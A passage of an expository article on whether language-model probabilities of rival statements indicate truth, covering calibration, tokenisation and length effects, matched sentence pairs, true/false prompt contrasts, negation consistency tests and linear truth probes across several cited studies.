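| 50% right, 50% one mistake | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% right, 80% one misconception | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |

In the third row, which group is larger depends on chance. With only 50 samples, the larger group's share would average about 0.56 instead of 0.50, so even this model would look slightly overconfident.

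Nakkiran and colleagues found low errors, so it is unlikely that most of their questions resemble the second or fourth row. The low errors fit the first row well, especially if we add questions on which the text is accurate but the model has learned little. Disagreement in the text and gaps in what the model has learned both make its sampled answers vary, and we can't tell from the samples alone which is responsible.

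A model can also be perfectly calibrated across a mix of questions just by matching how often each answer appears in its training data. Suppose that for each of ten questions, one answer makes up 80% of the relevant text, and that this answer is true for eight questions and a misconception for the other two. A model that matches the text will be 80% confident in the common answer to all ten questions and right on eight. It is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but its probabilities reflect only how common each answer is and don't distinguish the misconceptions from the true answers.

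## Can the probabilities of rival statements be used to tell which is true?

Suppose we don't know whether Marie Curie was born in Warsaw or in Wrocław, and a base model gives the Warsaw sentence a higher probability. We can't see the training text, so these two probabilities are all we have. They partly reflect how often people write each version, but they also depend on features of the sentences unrelated to truth or to what people believe.

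### What else moves the comparison

Length is the simplest of these. Suppose a true answer has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a false answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The true answer has a total probability of 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, and the false one has 0.3³ = 0.027. The false answer is more probable overall, although each of its tokens is less likely. Averaging the log-probability per token fixes this case, because it in effect compares 0.5 with 0.3.

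But the average depends on how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides each word. Suppose "Warsaw" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "Wrocław" has a probability of 0.02. If "Wrocław" is also one token, the average for "Warsaw" is ten times higher. If the tokeniser cuts "Wrocław" into three tokens, its average per token is 0.02^(1/3) ≈ 0.27, which is higher than the 0.20 for "Warsaw". The last two tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict once the first has appeared.

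Rare names cause trouble when they come early in a sentence. In this invented example, each sentence starts with the name of a city:

| Sentence | Probability of the name | Probability of the rest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.0000002 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.00010 | 0.004 | 0.0000004 |

The words "is the capital of Australia" are five times as likely after "Canberra" as after "Sydney", but people write about Sydney ten times as often, so the false sentence is more probable. If both sentences start with "The capital of Australia is", the shared words cancel and only the probability of the last word affects the comparison.

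Mass splitting can also affect the true answer, because its probability is divided when people can word it in several ways. Asked which city the Empire State Building is in, a model might give 0.22 to "New York", 0.18 to "New York City", 0.12 to "NYC" and 0.25 to "Chicago". The right answer has 0.52 in total, yet "Chicago" is the most likely string. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, calls this problem surface form competition and credits Holtzman and colleagues with demonstrating it in 2021. We can add up the probabilities of the wordings, or sample answers and group them by meaning, but both take more work than comparing two numbers. Katz instead has models choose a number on a fixed scale, and keeps the formatting and the spaces before each answer the same.

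The last influence is how likely people are to mention a fact. In a flock of 95 white sheep and 5 black ones, people might remark on a white sheep's colour 1% of the time and a black sheep's 40% of the time. That makes 0.95 remarks about white sheep for every 2 about black ones, so 68% of the remarks are about black sheep. A model that matched this text would give "black" a probability of 0.68 after "The colour of the sheep was". If we took the more likely answer as the true one, we would be wrong about 95 of the 100 sheep, even though every remark in the text was true.

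### Matched pairs

Linguists have a similar problem with grammar. They often test a language model by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and critics object that probability isn't the same as grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) defend the practice in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, but only for closely matched pairs of sentences.

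In their account, a writer starts with a message *m* and usually puts it into words correctly, but makes an error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, then for two sentences with the same message that are one error apart,

$$\frac{P(\text{grammatical})}{P(\text{ungrammatical})} \approx \frac{P(m)\,(1-\varepsilon)}{P(m)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/K} = \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

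The probability of the message cancels, so with ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the ungrammatical one, whether the message is common or rare.

When two sentences aren't matched for message, a difference in how common their messages are can outweigh a difference in grammaticality. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". If people write about an unnamed "he" going to the store 10,000 times as often as about a Cordelia, the ungrammatical sentence is ten times as likely as the grammatical one, even though its error lowers its probability by a factor of 1,000.

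The researchers tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. But when the researchers pooled the sentences, none of the five scores they tried separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75, including two that corrected for how common each word is.

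Comparing matched statements helps with truth for the same reason. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" have the same length, the same subject and almost the same words, so most of the influences above cancel out.

However, a true sentence and a false one can't share a message. If both are grammatical, the error terms cancel instead, and what remains is

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \approx \frac{P(m_{\text{true}})}{P(m_{\text{false}})}$$

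When a true and a false statement are perfectly matched, the ratio of their probabilities is just the ratio of how often people set out to make each claim. If people set out to make both equally often, the ratio is 1. A perfectly matched pair for testing grammar differs only in grammar, but one for testing truth can also differ in how often people make the two claims.

The parallel holds when the falsehood is a slip. Someone who types 1988 when they mean 1989 has the right message but expresses it wrongly, and any particular slip is rare. But people who repeat a misconception mean what they write, so the parallel fails in that case.

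### One claim under two prompts

Another way to cancel unwanted influences is to keep the claim the same and change the prompt before it. Srey and colleagues measure each claim's log-probability twice, once after a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same prompt with "false" in place of "true". They subtract the second log-probability from the first, divide by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of prompts. If the model has learned what true and false statements look like, a true claim should be relatively more likely after the first prompt.

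Suppose a ten-token claim has a log-probability of −20 after the "true" prompt and −23 after the "false" one. The difference is 3, or 0.3 per token. A rare name in the claim might lower both figures by 8, to −28 and −31, but the difference would still be 3. Srey and colleagues convert the per-token difference to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns 0.3 into 0.57.

They also show when this number should be well calibrated. Call the gap between the model's log-probability and the ideal one the model's error. Suppose the errors under the two prompts have the same average, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and that true and false claims are as common as the method assumes. Then

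$$\text{calibration error} \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where the calibration error is a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. Errors that are the same under both prompts cancel completely. The proof doesn't say how strongly the errors of real models are correlated, so the method still needs a test.

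For that test, Srey and colleagues used 48,680 short true and false statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. The same statements appear in eight languages, with about 6,085 in each, and the researchers describe the split between true and false as balanced. They ran 12 models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives average results for three languages.

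| Score | English AUROC | English ECE | Hindi AUROC | Hindi ECE | Thai AUROC | Thai ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Plain negative log-likelihood | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
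| Contrast between two prompts | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Normalised P(True) is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Without that division, the English AUROC was only 0.62.

The statements are about different subjects, so ranking them is harder than comparing two answers to one question. In English, the contrast ranked them best, but only modestly better than the plain log-likelihood. Across all eight languages, the contrast and normalised P(True) had nearly equal scores, 0.689 and 0.694.

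The first two rows have low English ECEs but AUROCs near chance. Similarly, in Hindi and Thai the contrast had by far the lowest ECE of any score but an AUROC of only about 0.6. Srey and colleagues checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The contrast got about 0.25 in both languages, as a constant score of 0.5 would. They conclude that its low ECE in these languages comes partly from scores bunched around the middle.

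The good calibration also depends on the mix of true and false statements. The contrast's ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 as the share of false statements moved from an even split towards 10% or 90%. Giving the method the correct share brought the ECE down to as little as 0.04 and left the AUROC the same, but a reader with two statements from the internet seldom knows that share.

The type of model also matters. With base models and plain prompts, normalised P(True), which involves asking the model directly whether a statement is true, had an AUROC of 0.78 across the eight languages, and the contrast had 0.74. With instruction-tuned models in a chat format, the contrast fell to 0.65 and normalised P(True) fell to 0.55, which is little better than chance.

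The models may have contained the relevant facts despite their weak results in Hindi. Srey and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter base model to give Hindi statements the same contrast as their English translations, without labels showing which statements were true. On new Hindi statements, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. The model evidently had information in English that its Hindi probabilities didn't reflect.

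None of this separates truth from popularity, because nobody counted how often the true and false statements occur in the models' training text, and most of the false ones are probably rare. The contrast might do no better than plain probability on misconceptions, since people who believe them also present them as fact.

### Negation and incompatible claims

If the probabilities measured truth, they would have to be logically consistent. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and neither can "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested base models for this consistency in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*.

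The first difficulty is that almost every completion has a low probability. A small model called SmolLM2-135M gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.000033 after "A computer is an". The order is right, and the first number is about 170 times the second, but even the first is too low to look like the probability of a true statement. It is low because many other words would also complete the sentence truthfully.

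Richardson and colleagues therefore rescale each probability by the number of plausible next words. They take the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, calculate the entropy H of that group and add it to the log-odds of the completion:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + H$$

This multiplies the odds by e^H, which is 53 for the negative sentence and 61 for the positive one. The paper reports rescaled probabilities of 0.58 and 0.001, but the formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002 with these entropies. "Airplane" is far more likely after "not" on either calculation, although the difference affects the consistency test.

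The test treats the two rescaled probabilities, p and q, as independent chances that each completion is acceptable. The chance that exactly one is acceptable is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and a model passes if this is above 0.5, the value for random guessing. For "airplane", the model passes with the paper's numbers (0.58) but fails with the recalculated ones (0.23).

Across 12 models from three families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the pass rates were mostly low:

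| Test | Example | Models that did worst and best |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | A golden retriever is a dog / is not a dog | 16% and 23% |
| Incompatible locations | Paris is in Germany / in France | 9% and 32% |
| Incompatible categories | A golden retriever is a mammal / a reptile | 49% and 68% |

A model can fail the test even when it gives the true statement a higher probability than the false one. If "France" has a rescaled probability of 0.10 and "Germany" has 0.001, the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin, but the chance that exactly one is acceptable is only about 0.10. The probabilities may be low because "Paris is in" is often followed by something other than a country. The low pass rates are good evidence that we can't read these numbers as probabilities of truth, but weaker evidence about how well they rank rival statements.

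Larger models didn't do consistently better or worse on these three tests, but they did do worse on implication. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so the second statement must be at least as likely to be true as the first. In the Gemma-3 family, the pass rate on such pairs fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest. On a test with an extra step (a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal), it fell from 81% to 40%. Pass rates on both tests also fell with model size in the Llama and Qwen families.

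Richardson and colleagues traced the decline to how the models divide their probability. In the smallest Gemma model, the rescaled probability of the broader statement averaged 0.17 higher than that of the specific one. In the largest, it averaged 0.24 lower. They warn that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners. A likely explanation is that people who describe a golden retriever usually call it a dog and seldom a mammal, and that larger models predict this better. If so, this is another case of the sheep problem, and it grows as models improve at predicting text.

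### Reading the model's internal activations

Negation also produces some of the clearest cases in which false statements are more probable than true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, calculated the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", −0.63 for negated versions of these statements, and −0.89 for negated statements about what Spanish words mean. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France a higher probability than any other country. Someone who picked the more probable of two negated statements would usually pick the false one.

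Marks and Tegmark looked at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer to make its prediction. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of true and false statements. One probe uses only the difference between the average state for true statements and the average for false ones.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether these hidden states affect the model's output. They gave a model labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and replaced some of its hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the states at the end of the sentence about Chicago made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE". These states come after the city's name, so Marks and Tegmark suggest that they hold information about whether the whole statement is true.

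*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) directly compares hidden states with output probabilities. It pairs every right answer to a question with every wrong one, including different wordings, and measures how well a model knows the fact by the fraction of pairs in which a score taken from the model is higher for the right answer. In the Empire State Building example, string probability would get 0, because "Chicago" is more probable than each of the three correct wordings.

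They asked three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. They then compared a linear probe with three scores from the output: the probability of the answer, the same probability averaged per token, and P(True).

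In all three models, the probe ranked answers better than any of the output scores did, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe put the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the answer with the best probe score improved accuracy by 12% relative to taking the most likely token at each step.

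This is good evidence that output probabilities leave out information the model has. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions with marked answers and did no such training for the output scores. The probe couldn't have memorised the test answers, which were about other facts. It could have learned what right answers to these four types of question tend to look like, although the researchers chose types whose answers are hard to guess. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the extra training.

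A broader objection is that a probe finds whatever separates the true examples from the false ones, which may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on statements about cities might detect "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. Such a probe would work on ordinary statements but fail on negated ones, where the false version contains the closely associated pair. They therefore also trained probes on statements together with their negations. To check that the probes weren't just detecting probable text, they used text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word.

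*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, shows how large this problem can be. It reports a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B that separated true from false positive statements with an AUROC of 0.98. On negated statements, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.08, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.95 on the negated statements, which shows that the activations contained the information needed to separate them. Even so, a probe fitted only to positive statements would have misled anyone who used it on negated ones.

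Punctuation can matter too, because if the sentence ends without a full stop, its last token is the answer, and the hidden state there mixes any information about truth with information about which word it is. Vicidomini found that, without the full stop, the average AUROC was already 0.53 at the input layer, before the model had computed anything. With the full stop, it was 0.50 at that layer, because the last token is the same in both sentences.

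Probes also do worse on facts that a model hasn't learned well, and they can't recover facts that it hasn't learned at all. The same method had an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts, but 0.79 on 250 pairs from a harder collection, for which the model could complete only about a third of the facts correctly.

None of these probe studies matched true and false statements for how often people write them. The tests on negated statements do show that a good probe detects more than the probability of the string. But a model could pass them by storing which claims people usually make and reversing the result when a statement contains "not". To show that a probe detects truth instead, it would have to work on questions where most of the text is wrong, or where true and false answers are equally common.

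### When the comparison is informative

The comparison is most useful when most people who write about the subject get the answer right, the model has seen enough text to learn it, and the two statements differ in only one word or number near the end. A large difference in probability then probably means that the more probable statement is true. We can check this by trying the same comparison on similar questions with known answers.

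The result of such a check applies only to questions similar to those tested. Suppose the true statement is more probable for 85% of ordinary questions, but for only 30% of questions that involve a popular misconception. If 5% of the questions involve a misconception, choosing the more probable statement is right about 82% of the time. But people tend to look for help when a matter is in dispute. If 60% of the questions they ask involve a misconception, the same method is right 52% of the time.

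We can easily detect some failures by rewording both statements, swapping the order of their parts or negating them, and checking whether the preference reverses when it should. A preference that depends on the wording is weak evidence of truth. But even an answer that stays the same over repeated attempts can change when the context does. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They measured generated answers, but probabilities depend on context in the same way.

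Xu and colleagues found that answers held up better when the model also answered related questions correctly. This suggests that a model's preference between rival statements can also be checked against its answers to related questions. If a model favours Sydney as the capital of Australia but places the Australian parliament in Canberra, we have a reason to distrust the first preference. The check won't expose a misconception if the model also favours false claims that support it.

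These checks help least when the two versions are about equally common. A model that slightly favours the true version might then give it a probability of 0.51 and the false version 0.49, a ratio of 1.04. If a rarer name or a slightly odd phrase makes just one other token in the true version just over 4% less probable, the order reverses. Averaging over many wordings could recover such a small lead, but only if the effects of wording don't mostly favour one version.
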